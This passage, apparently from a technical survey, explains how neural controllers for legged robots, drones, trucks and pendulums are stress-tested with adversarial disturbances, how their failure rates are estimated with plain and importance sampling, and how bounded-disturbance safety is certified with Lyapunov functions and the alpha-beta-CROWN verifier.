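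Shi and colleagues then retrained the controller in simulation, with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept this chance low to avoid making the controller overcautious. New adversaries could not topple the simulated robot when it used the retrained controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood these attacks while an operator pushed it. Ordinary performance hardly changed, with the average speed error on four kinds of terrain changing by less than 0.01 metres per second.

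These results are better than those of Lechner and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect. Shi and colleagues started from a working controller, mixed in few attacks and trained in simulation, where data are plentiful. Their experiment with the simple controller also shows that retraining can protect mainly against the kind of attack used in it. They first let the adversary push the robot sideways in only one direction and retrained the controller on these attacks. A new adversary that could push both ways made the robot fall again, mostly with pushes from the other side.

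### Searching with access only to inputs and outputs

Testers often cannot inspect a controller's program, for instance when a supplier keeps it secret. Ghai, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification*, search for harmful disturbances by watching only the commands that the controller issues. The plant has the form

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

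and the cost at each step is a quadratic function of the state and the command. The generator computes the disturbance from the last H commands:

w(k) = M₁ u(k−1) + … + M_H u(k−H)

After each step, the algorithm uses all the costs so far to estimate which matrices M would have caused the most damage, adds some randomness, and uses the result to generate the next disturbance. It learns within a single run, whereas the adversaries of Zhang and colleagues need many episodes. The algorithm can treat the controller as a black box, but it has to know A, B and the cost.

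Ghai and colleagues prove a bound on the regret, which here is the total cost that the best fixed generator of this form would have caused minus the total cost that the algorithm caused. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps T, so the average regret per step tends to zero.

A simplified example with the cart shows how the guarantee depends on the number of steps. Suppose the cost is x² per step, the generators under comparison make steady pushes of up to 0.2, and the regret over T steps is at most 2√T. The worst push holds the cart at x = 0.4, for a cost of 0.16 per step. Over 10,000 steps, its total cost is about 1,600 and the regret is at most 200, so the algorithm must cause a cost of at least about 1,400. Over 100 steps, the worst push causes a total cost of about 16 and the regret bound is 20, so the algorithm isn't guaranteed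 to cause any cost.

The bound also puts an upper limit on the cost. If the algorithm causes a total cost of 1,400, no generator in the comparison could have caused more than 1,600. Most searches provide no such limit. However, the limit applies only to generators of the given form, and the calculation keeps the controller's recorded commands fixed, whereas a real controller would have reacted differently to other disturbances. A high cost is also not the same as a failure, since a push that holds the cart at 0.4 for an hour adds far more cost than one that throws it off the track in three steps.

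In tests on random linear plants with a standard optimal controller, the algorithm produced the most harmful disturbances of the six generators tested. On a scale where it scored 1, disturbances of the same size in random directions scored 0.33, and the disturbance that H-infinity theory prescribes scored 0.98. Ghai and colleagues also tested generated wind in a realistic simulator against PX4, a widely used drone autopilot. The H-infinity wind was much less effective against PX4 than against the simulator's own controller, while the new algorithm adapted and remained harmful. A drone is not a linear plant, so the algorithm used a linear approximation around hovering flight, and the regret bound does not cover this experiment.

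### Seeds and failures

Training is random, so Zhang and colleagues trained 21 controllers with each method, attacked them all and reported the one with median robustness. This avoids reporting a lucky run, but it doesn't show how much robustness varies between runs, which matters to an engineer who can train only one or two controllers. Mohan and colleagues ran 600 episodes for each combination but list only one trained controller per algorithm and task, so their results don't show this variation either.

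Averages can also hide failures within a single controller. One HalfCheetah controller in the study by Zhang and colleagues earned 2170 on average under attack, with a standard deviation of 2097 over 50 episodes, so some episodes must have gone far better than others. Glossop and colleagues discovered only by replaying the runs from their periodic-wave tests that the two adversarial methods failed more often than the standard ones. A useful report lists each trained controller's undisturbed return, its return under the strongest attack, and its number of failures out of the number of episodes.

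### What a failed search supports

Several searches in the study by Shi and colleagues found no failures, although failures existed. The random pushes never toppled the robot when it ran the simple controller, and neither did the adversary that minimised the controller's reward. The researchers also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to make the robot fall by using joysticks to push it and change its commands. Only three succeeded in the five minutes each was given, while the learned adversary made the robot fall in 1.4 seconds on average.

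A failed search is stronger evidence of robustness if the same search succeeds on a comparable controller. Shi and colleagues' method toppled the original controller with orientation errors of 3 degrees but did not topple the retrained one with errors of 5. Even so, each run of the method tends to settle on a single way of causing a fall, so testers should repeat it with different seeds and goals. The adversary's strategy can also depend on the terrain. On simulated stairs, it first turned the robot towards an edge and then made it fall, which it did not do on flat ground.

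If 1,000 independent random trials produce no failure, the failure probability per trial is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided that disturbances in operation follow the same distribution as in the test. Tests against a learned adversary give no such bound, because the adversary chooses disturbances for the harm they do. Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures, but it can also miss them. Finding no counterexample proves that none exists only if a verifier has covered the whole disturbance set. After any other search, a tester can claim only that a named method found no failure, with a stated amount of simulation and stated limits on the disturbances.

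## Estimating how often the controller fails

A search for failures can ignore how likely each disturbance is, but an estimate of the failure rate cannot. Let w stand for everything random in one episode, such as the starting state, the pushes and the sensor errors, and let p(w) be its probability density in operation. Let F(w) equal 1 if the frozen controller fails in that episode and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is

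P = ∫ F(w) p(w) dw

The integral adds up the probability of all the disturbances that cause a failure. The plant and the controller determine F, while the environment determines p, so the same drone has different failure probabilities at a calm site and a windy one. For a real plant, w may contain hundreds of numbers, and a tester can find F(w) only by running the episode. The simplest estimate, plain Monte Carlo sampling, is the share of failures among n episodes whose disturbances are drawn from p(w).

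Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2023), in *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control*, use "reliability" for a different quantity, a score of how well a controller has learned a given state. They start with two identical networks and train one to differ from the other on the states that occur in training. If the outputs differ by d, the score is d/(1 + d), which is 0 for no difference and 0.9 for a difference of 9. The score is useful for choosing between controllers while the plant runs, but a score of 0.9 does not mean that the controller succeeds in 90% of episodes, because the calculation does not count failures.

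### What a clean record supports

If the failure probability is P, then n independent episodes all succeed with probability (1 − P)^n. A tester who has seen no failure can reject every P that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest P that remains satisfies (1 − P)^n = 0.05. For small P, ln(1 − P) is close to −P, so

P ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a controller completes n test episodes without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ten thousand such episodes therefore show a rate of at most 3 in 10,000, and showing a rate of at most one in a million takes about 3 million. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. A single failure among the n episodes raises the 95% limit to 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n. The tester has to fix n beforehand and count every failure, because anyone who starts again after each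 failure will eventually complete n episodes without one.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company should sell the car only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would have to drive the car 300 million miles without a crash.

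### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Aviation requirements are much stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a tester would wait about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average to see one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

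Butler and Finelli also examine a possible shortcut, the reliability growth model. Engineers repeatedly test a program until it fails and then repair it, and the model extrapolates from the failure rates after each repair. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Retraining a controller on each failure that a search finds is a similar cycle, and extrapolating its progress would have the same problem.

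Simulation reduces the waiting time but not the number of missions required. Supporting a failure rate of one in a billion missions takes 3 billion missions without a failure, or 30 billion hours. Ten thousand computers, each simulating a thousand times faster than real time, would need about four months. The result would describe the simulated plant, and the real one may fail at a different rate.

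Littlewood also concludes, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that one can scientifically justify claiming only relatively modest levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Importance sampling

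Plain sampling spends almost all its episodes on harmless disturbances. Importance sampling draws from another density q(w), under which failures are common, and corrects for the change. Each failure counts with a weight of p(w)/q(w), the ratio of how often the disturbance occurs in operation to how often the tester drew it:

estimate = (1/n) × sum of F(w) p(w)/q(w) over all n samples

The average of this estimate over many repetitions is exactly P, provided that q is positive wherever a failure can occur in operation.

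Suppose the disturbance is a single number with a standard normal distribution, and the controller fails if it exceeds 4. The true failure probability is 3.2 in 100,000, so 1,000 plain samples would probably contain no failure at all. Now draw the samples from a normal distribution centred at 4. Half of them exceed 4 and fail. The weight is

exp(−w²/2) / exp(−(w − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4w)

A failure at w = 4 has a weight of 0.00034, and one at w = 5 has a weight of 0.000006. The average weight of a failing sample is 0.000063, and half the samples fail, so the estimate is about 0.000032, which matches the true value. With 1,000 samples, its standard error is about 7% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 7 million samples for the same precision.

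The raw failure share of 50% is more than 15,000 times the true probability. The raw share depends on where the tester centred the distribution, as the following table shows for 1,000 samples.

| Centre of the sampling distribution | Samples that fail | Standard error relative to the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 0.003% | 560% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 23% |
| 4 | 50% | 7% |
| 6 | 97.7% | 18% |
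| 8 | 99.997% | 330% |

If the sampling distribution is centred at 8, nearly every sample fails, but the estimate is almost worthless because the distribution rarely draws samples just above 4, where the most likely failures lie. Each sample it does draw there has an enormous weight. An adversary trained to cause as many failures as possible has the same problem. Its success rate is not the controller's failure rate, and its samples may give a poor estimate even when weighted correctly.

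### Learning where the failures are

In the example, the tester knew that failures start at 4. With a real controller, the tester must first find the dangerous region, and a good controller fails too rarely to provide many examples to learn from. Uesato and colleagues spent 300,000 episodes training a simulated humanoid to stand. The finished controller fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so learning to predict falls from the finished controller alone would have taken more episodes than training it did.

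They used the controller's own past instead. Early versions fall often, and the training program had already recorded which starting positions led to a fall. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the starting condition, the stage of training and the outcome of every training episode.
2. Train a network to predict the failure probability f(x) from the starting condition x and the stage of training.
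3. Draw starting conditions from their ordinary distribution, and keep each one with probability √f(x), evaluated for the finished controller.
4. Run the finished controller from those that remain, and divide each failure by √f(x) to undo the selection, with a constant that corrects for the share kept.

Selecting starting positions by the square root of f minimises the variance if f is exact. Suppose 99% of starting positions are easy, with a failure probability of one in a million, and 1% are hard, with a failure probability of one in a hundred. The square roots are 0.001 and 0.1, so the tester runs easy and hard positions about equally often and needs about one twenty-fifth as many episodes as plain sampling for the same precision. Selecting by f itself would be too aggressive, because only about one run in a hundred would start from an easy position, and a failure there would carry a very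 large weight.

An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as f is nonzero wherever the controller can fail. In practice, a predicted value close to zero there has almost the same effect as zero.

To find a first failure, Uesato and colleagues picked the start with the highest predicted risk from each random batch. Across five humanoid controllers, this took a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random starts. In a driving simulator, the figures were 5 and 1,000. Replaying the starts that had made the humanoid fall under earlier controllers, most recent first, took 10,000 episodes, so the finished controller had already learned to handle most of them. Estimating the failure rate requires many failures, but Uesato and colleagues report that this also became faster by orders of magnitude.

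The method assumes that the finished controller fails in ways related to its earlier failures. Training against an adversary may make this assumption less likely to hold, because it specifically removes the failures that the adversary finds.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, in simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than tree search, an earlier method, and discovered failures that were more likely to occur.

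The tester trains a policy that chooses the disturbance at every step. The policy's reward at step k is log p(w(k)), the logarithm of that disturbance's probability density. If the episode ends without a failure, the policy receives a large penalty, which grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles during the episode. Adding log densities is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so among all failing sequences of independent disturbances, the most likely one has the highest total reward. For the cart with Gaussian pushes, and leaving out a constant, three pushes of 0.6 score −13.5 and the growing pushes of 0.19, 0.38 and 0.76 score −9.5, so training favors the growing pushes.

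*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a commercial driving system for trucks. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane. The disturbance is an error in that vehicle's perceived position, with a standard deviation along the road of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance. Warner and colleagues compared plain sampling with adaptive stress testing and with a diffusion model that samples failures, the method Wang and colleagues had used at the simulated crossroads.

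| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors in collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Only the first row supports an estimate of how often the controller fails. Its 2,000 runs without a collision put the collision probability in this scenario below 0.15% with 95% confidence, if the error model is right. The collisions in the other rows prove that the probability in the simulator is not zero, but estimating it from them would require weighting the samples, and the study does not report a weighted rate.

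The log-probabilities suggest that the stress-testing policy mostly found very unlikely errors, even though it was rewarded for finding likely ones. One pattern can also dominate its samples, which Warner and colleagues call mode collapse. When they moved the cut-in point by 5 metres either way, the same policy caused a collision in all 200 runs. The diffusion model's failures were likelier and more varied, but each took about 22 times as much computing. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of the diffusion model's nine collisions, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. Sorting failures by cause in this way is useful for repairing a system, whatever its failure rate.

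A simple academic driving model collided in 40.1% of plain runs in the same comparison, so failures may have been easy to find for a method developed on such a model. Both search methods also found failures in commercial software, where plain sampling found none.

### The failure rate of a legged robot

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports weighted failure rates. One of the controlled systems is a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot that walks over bumps and dips of up to 10 centimetres. The robot fails if it falls, takes a hard knock to the body or thigh, gets stuck, or does not reach the end of the course in time.

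At each step, the program can choose from 10,000 bumps that differ in position, width and height. All are assumed to be equally likely in operation. A small network scores the risk of each bump given the robot's current posture. If at least one score exceeds 0.3, the program usually selects bumps in proportion to their scores, with 1% uniform selection mixed in. Otherwise it normally selects uniformly. The weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps. If the program picked three bumps with twice their ordinary probability and the rest as usual, those three steps each have weight 1/2, so a failure in that episode counts as 1/8 of a failure.

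He and colleagues ran about 120,000 weighted episodes for each controller. They used the same risk network to collect training data for a specialist controller, which takes over from the original when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

| Controller | Failures per 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.58 |
| After one round of training on random terrain | 3.57 |
| After three rounds on random terrain | 3.89 |
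| After three rounds on risky terrain, threshold 0.8 | 2.48 |
| After six rounds on risky terrain, threshold 0.8 | 2.43 |
| The same, threshold 0.5 | 1.47 |

The final rate is 59% below the original. Almost half of the reduction came from lowering the threshold, without any further training. The random-terrain controllers also had different training settings, so the table does not isolate the effect of choosing risky terrain.

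The weighted test produced at least 681 failures of the original controller, because that many episodes changed from failure to success between the original controller and the final one. Plain sampling would have produced about 43 in the same number of episodes. More failures usually make an estimate more precise, but the gain depends on the weights. If the risk network gave a dangerous bump a score near zero while other bumps scored above 0.3, the program would select that bump at a hundredth of its ordinary frequency. A single failure on it could then count as 100 episodes and more than triple the estimate of 3.58. The same network guides the training, the switching and the test, so underrating a danger would affect all three.

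The weights matter even more in small tests. He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate, using 50 weighted trials. The weights were so uneven that the trials carried about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% interval 6.2 to 16.7%) to 3.7% (1.3 to 6.6%). These intervals don't account for uncertainty in the risk network or the choice of threshold.

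### Confidence limits for weighted samples

The 3/n rule does not apply to weighted samples, because a few failures with large weights can dominate the result. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a limit that holds for any finite number of samples. They first cap the weights by drawing a share α of the samples from a distribution concentrated on suspected failures and the rest from the ordinary distribution. No weight can then exceed M = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β,

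P ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7M ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where N is the number of samples, Z the weighted estimate and V the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. Better targeting reduces V and so tightens the limit.

One test used a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights, with a million samples, α = 0.15 and a confidence of 99.9999%. The resulting upper limit on the failure probability was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for the ordinary binomial limit from a million plain samples. The true value was about 0.0137. The failure model missed some failing states, but the samples from the ordinary distribution still covered them. The quadrotor had a conventional controller rather than a neural one, but the formula is the same for both.

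These failures are common enough for plain sampling to work well too. For rare ones, the last term of the formula, about 8.6M/N at 95% confidence, becomes an obstacle. Even with a weighted estimate of zero, a claim of one in a million would take at least 8.6 million samples, whereas 3 million plain episodes without a failure support the same claim. In the normal example with a threshold of 4, with 1,000 samples, half of them from the distribution centred at 4, the formula cannot give a limit below 1.7%, though the typical error of the estimate is a small fraction of 3.2 in 100,000. The limit is much larger because it has to allow for failures that the sampling distribution does not cover, while the standard error describes only how much the estimate varies when the distribution does cover them.

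### Statistical model checking

A tester who only needs to know whether the failure probability exceeds a maximum ε can use statistical model checking. The tester chooses ε and an acceptable risk of error δ in advance, then samples until there is enough evidence to decide. The tester only has to be able to run independent episodes, and needs no proof about the network or the equations of the plant.

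Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, combine statistical verification with training. Their program trains a neural controller on a set of starting states and disturbances, then tests it on new ones. If a test run violates a safety limit or falls short of the required performance, the program adds that run to the training set, retrains the controller, and restarts the test from zero. When the controller passes the test, the program enlarges the region of starting states. One version of the controller also trains with noise in its measurements and commands.

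They chose 1% for both ε and δ. By the zero-failure formula, 459 episodes without a failure are enough to support a claim at these levels. The following table gives the estimated share of scenarios with a safety violation. A classical mathematical method certifies the first region for a linear model. The enlarged region is 6 times as large for the cart and pole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor.

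| Controller | Cart and pole, first region | Enlarged | Quadrotor, first region | Enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curcio and colleagues, with or without noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft actor-critic | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| With a stability-based reward | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| With penalties for violations | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| As a correction to a linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

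The last four controllers were trained with domain randomisation and reached similar average returns on each plant, yet their violation rates range from 2.55% to 54.05%. Training that achieved a good average return under varied conditions evidently did not keep them within the limits. Curcio and colleagues trained their own controllers directly on discovered violations, using as many as 1,000 processor cores, so the comparison is between complete procedures rather than training objectives.

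An entry of 0% means only that the true rate is at most 1%, with 99% confidence. A drone with a 1% failure rate that flies 20 times a day would fail every five days on average. The 99% confidence also applies to each test separately. If the program tested 50 successive controllers that all failed in just over 1% of scenarios, the chance that at least one passed by luck could approach 40%. Dividing δ among the planned tests would prevent this, but each test would need more episodes.

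### What voids an estimate

As with the cart, a small error in the assumed spread can change the estimated failure rate a lot. In the normal example, failures are more than four times as common with a standard deviation of 1.1 as with 1. The tester can check this sensitivity without new runs by computing new weights for the existing ones.

How the sensor errors are distributed over time is harder to check. Warner and colleagues treat their error model as a requirement, so a truck whose sensors meet it should be at least as safe as the simulated one. But a badly mounted sensor could be wrong by 1 metre in the same direction for the whole manoeuvre and still meet a limit on the spread of errors at each moment. Their model draws each error separately, which makes such a sequence extremely unlikely.

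**Dependent episodes.** Suppose a tester runs 10,000 episodes on 100 randomly generated terrains, 100 episodes on each, and sees no failure. If the terrain alone determines whether the robot falls, the tester has only 100 independent cases. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then 3%, a hundred times higher than the 3 in 10,000 that would apply if all the episodes were independent.

**Failures that the sampler never reaches.** If the controller in the normal example also fails when w is below −4, the true probability of failure doubles to 6.3 in 100,000. A distribution centred at 4 produces a value below −4 about six times in 10^16 samples, so in practice the estimate stays at 3.2 in 100,000. The calculated standard error also stays at 7%, so it doesn't reveal that half the failures are missing. The estimate is still correct on average, because the extremely rare samples below −4 would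 have very large weights.

Mixing in ordinary samples limits the weights, but 500 ordinary samples have only a 1.6% chance of including a failure below −4. A tester can instead run separate searches in different directions and compare the results. But a diffusion model trained to generate varied failures can still miss whole kinds of them.

An estimate of the failure rate applies only to the weights that were tested, so a retrained controller needs a new one. In the Go2 experiments, the final controller failed much less often overall than the original controller, but it failed in 335 episodes where the original had succeeded. Replaying only the original's failures would have missed all of these. Curcio and colleagues therefore restart their test after every change to the controller. A new threshold or a new filter in front of the sensors also requires a new test, since either changes the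 commands that reach the plant.

### Whether adversarial training makes failures harder to measure

He et al. point out that as a controller improves, random disturbances reveal its remaining failures less often. Plain sampling needs about 280,000 episodes to collect 100 failures at the original Go2 controller's failure rate, and about 680,000 at the final controller's rate. By this argument, successful training against an adversary or a generator would make the resulting improvement harder to measure.

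This is correct if the tester wants to know the rate to within, for example, 10% of its value. But a buyer usually wants to know whether the rate is below a fixed limit. If the limit is 5 failures in 10,000 episodes, the test requires 6,000 episodes without a failure. The original Go2 controller would have a 12% chance of passing, and the final one a 41% chance. Both controllers meet the limit, but the final one is much more likely to pass a test of the same length.

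Importance sampling can stay accurate when failures become much rarer. If the threshold in the normal example moves from 4 to 5, failures become 110 times rarer. If the tester also moves the centre of the sampling distribution to 5, 1,000 samples give a standard error of 7.5%, only slightly above the earlier 7%. In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, the learned predictor helped more on the humanoid than on the driving controller, although the humanoid's failures were about a hundred times rarer.

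The main difficulty is finding where the threshold has moved. Training against an adversary removes the failures that adversary can find, and the remaining failures may be scattered or of a new kind, like the 335 on the Go2. A risk predictor trained on earlier versions of the controller could then direct samples to the wrong places, making the estimate too low. None of these studies measured how a sampler's coverage changes over successive rounds of adversarial training, so it is unknown how often this happens. A tester can guard against it by training the predictor on new failures of the final controller and keeping a large share of plain episodes, whose 3/n limit does not depend on any predictor.

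## Proving that bounded disturbances cannot cause failure

A certificate rules out failure for every disturbance within its bound, whereas an estimate from samples always leaves some probability of failure. The proof for the cart took one line of arithmetic. Nobody can do this by hand for a neural controller on a pendulum or a drone, because the next state depends on sines, motor limits and all the weights of the network. Engineers therefore either look for a function of the state that cannot rise above a certain level, or compute a set that contains every state the plant could reach.

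### Functions that cannot rise above a level

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, much like an energy. It is zero at the state where the plant should settle and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step. If such a function exists on a region the plant cannot leave, the plant settles from any start in that region. For the cart without disturbances, V = x² works because each step halves x and so divides V by four.

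With disturbances, V cannot fall at every step, since a push moves even a cart that stands in the middle. But V may still be unable to rise above some level ρ. The states where V is at most ρ then form an invariant set, one that the plant never leaves. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial, give a sufficient condition for this:

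V(next) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) + ψ(w)

Here κ is a number between 0 and 1, and ψ(w) limits how much a disturbance can add to V. If ψ(w) never exceeds ν, and ν/κ is at most ρ, the state stays in the set. For the cart, (0.5x + w)² is at most 0.5x² + 2w², so κ = 0.5 and ψ(w) = 2w². Pushes of up to 0.5 give ν = 0.5 and ν/κ = 1. V is also 1 at the ends of the track, so the condition recovers the bound of 0.5 on pushes exactly.

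As in the original proof for the cart, a condition on a single step covers runs of any length.

A barrier function h, such as 1 − x² for the cart, is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In continuous time, its rate of change must be at least −αh for some positive α, so h may fall quickly deep inside the safe set but must not fall at the edge. This proves that the plant stays safe, but not that it settles. A control barrier function only requires that, in each state, some permitted command keeps the plant safe. The neural network might not issue that command, so a proof about a particular controller has to use the network's own output.

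A storage function also limits how large the deviations become. With z for the error that the engineer wants to keep small, it satisfies

V(next) − V(x) ≤ γ²w² − z²

at every step. Adding up the steps of a run cancels all values of V except the first and the last. If the run starts where V is zero, the total of z² is therefore at most γ² times the total of w², which is the bound from H-infinity control. For the cart, with z = x, the function V = 2x² gives

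V(next) − V(x) = 4w² − x² − ½(x − 2w)²

The last term can only lower the right-hand side, so γ = 2, the norm of this loop.

For a more complicated plant, a second neural network can be trained to represent V. The inequality must then be checked for infinitely many combinations of state and disturbance.

### How a verifier covers a whole box

α,β-CROWN is a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a function over a box, meaning a range for each input. If the lower bound of F over the box is positive, F is positive everywhere in it. F may combine the plant's equations, the controller and V, because all of these consist of simple operations such as additions, multiplications and sines.

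The program encloses each operation between two straight lines and combines the lines, working backwards from the output to the inputs. The ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. For inputs from −1 to 1, the line 0.5(x + 1) lies on or above the ReLU, and any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below it.

For example, the cart's controller can be written with two ReLUs as u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x), which again equals −0.5x. If pushes are at most 0.4, the largest possible next position is 0.9, and a verifier has to show that it is below 1.

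| Method | Upper bound on the next position |
|---|---|
| Separate range for each term | 1.9 |
| Straight lines, lower line with α = 0 | 1.4 |
| Straight lines, lower line with α = 1 | 0.9 |
| Straight lines with α = 0, box split at x = 0 | 0.9 |

The first method adds the largest value of each term: 1 for the position, 0 and 0.5 for the two parts of the command, and 0.4 for the push. This treats the cart as if it were at both ends of the track at once. Bounding the ReLUs with straight lines preserves the terms' shared dependence on x, but a badly chosen slope still gives a bound above 1. Choosing a better slope or splitting the range of x at zero solves the problem. Both ReLUs are linear on each side of zero, so the split makes the bound exact.

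For larger problems, α,β-CROWN proceeds in three stages:

1. It searches for a violation by projected gradient descent. This method starts from many random points in the box, moves each one in the direction that makes F smaller, and brings it back whenever it leaves the box.
2. If the search fails, it computes bounds once for the whole box.
3. If these are too loose, it splits the box and computes new bounds for the parts, discards every part where the property now holds, and splits the rest again.

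The program can cut the longest edge of a box or the edge whose input most affects the bound. It processes tens of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

Splitting takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving every edge of a ten-dimensional box once gives 1,024 parts, and doing so three times gives about a billion. The program avoids most of these by splitting only the parts that remain undecided, but it loses this advantage if the bound is loose everywhere.

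The set where V is at most ρ is usually curved, but the verifier accepts only boxes. Li and colleagues therefore enclose the set in a box and check that every state x in the box either has V(x) above ρ or satisfies the required inequality and leads to a next state in the box. States in the corners of the box, outside the curved set, meet the first condition and need no further proof.

### Training against violations of the proof

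Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, combine a search for violations with this verifier. Their method aims to find a storage function and an invariant set under bounded disturbances. They note that earlier work, such as *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), had made progress on certifying stability without disturbances.

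The plant is a simulated pendulum, with a mass of 0.15 kilograms and a length of 0.5 metres, that a motor has to balance upright. The motor can exert at most 0.75 newton metres of torque, 2% more than it takes to hold the pendulum horizontal. A disturbance can apply up to a tenth of that torque in either direction. When the pendulum is at rest between about 67 and 113 degrees from upright, no controller can make the motor lift it straight back up against the strongest disturbance.

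The controller is a small recurrent network with eight neurons and two internal variables that serve as memory. The storage function is

V(x) = xᵀPx × (1 + 0.5 tanh(ψ(x) − ψ(0)))

where P is a positive definite matrix and ψ a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Since the second factor always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, V is zero at the upright position and positive elsewhere, whatever the weights. The network that supports the proof is therefore much larger than the controller.

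Training starts from a controller and a matrix P that an older method supplies. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose the largest level of V whose set fits inside the current box of states.
2. Draw random states and disturbances from the box, and penalise any violation of the proof conditions.
3. Use projected gradient descent to find worse violations, keep the worst in a buffer, and penalise these too. Random samples could miss violations that occupy only a thin sliver of the box.
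4. Penalise the storage function if it excludes any of 1,024 chosen states around the region that was provable at the start. This gives the region a reason to grow.
5. Adjust the controller and the storage function to reduce the total penalty.
6. Once the search has found no violation for several rounds, simulate runs from a larger box. Extend the box to cover the runs that settle, and stop training when it no longer grows.

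The search here is for a single state and disturbance that together violate an inequality, whereas RARL's adversary acts over whole episodes. The rest of the episode doesn't need to be searched because the inequality, once it holds everywhere, also applies at every later step.

After training, Junnarkar and colleagues freeze both networks and use α,β-CROWN to find the highest level ρ for which the conditions hold. They repeatedly halve the range of candidate levels, immediately rejecting any candidate for which gradient search finds a violation. Gradient search may miss violations during training, but this cannot produce a false certificate because the verifier checks the final conditions independently.

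### What the pendulum experiment found

The table gives the area of the certified region in radians times radians per second. For scale, an ellipse extending 1 radian to either side of upright and 4 radians per second in either direction has an area of 12.6. The first experiment includes the disturbing torque. The second has no external torque, but the motor's output may differ from the command by up to 25%.

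| Method | Area, disturbing torque | Minutes | Area, uncertain motor | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, before training | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| α,β-CROWN, only storage function trained | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| α,β-CROWN, both trained | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

Most of the gain over the older matrix method comes from the verifier. With the same controller and storage function, α,β-CROWN certifies an area 51 times as large as the matrix method does. The matrix method assumes only that the sine and the motor limit lie between two straight lines, so its proof must also hold for many systems that aren't pendulums. α,β-CROWN uses the actual equations and bounds them with straight lines only over small boxes.

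Training enlarges the region that can be proven safe by another factor of 1.5, from 8.2 to 12.5. More than half of this increase, from 8.2 to 10.8, was achieved with the same controller, so the pendulum was just as safe in the added region before the proof. The rest involves a different controller, but it could mean that the new controller is easier to verify rather than that it withstands more, because the experiment does not measure the true safe region.

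Junnarkar and colleagues also compared the certified area with the area where gradient search found no violation of the conditions. Before training, both were 8.2. After training, the search found no violation over an area of 13.1, of which the verifier could certify 12.5. The conditions may or may not hold on the remaining 0.6. The researchers attribute this gap to the trained storage function, whose more complicated shape makes the bounds looser. Training can therefore enlarge the provable region while making verification harder. The last row took 32 minutes, 6 for training and 26 for verification.

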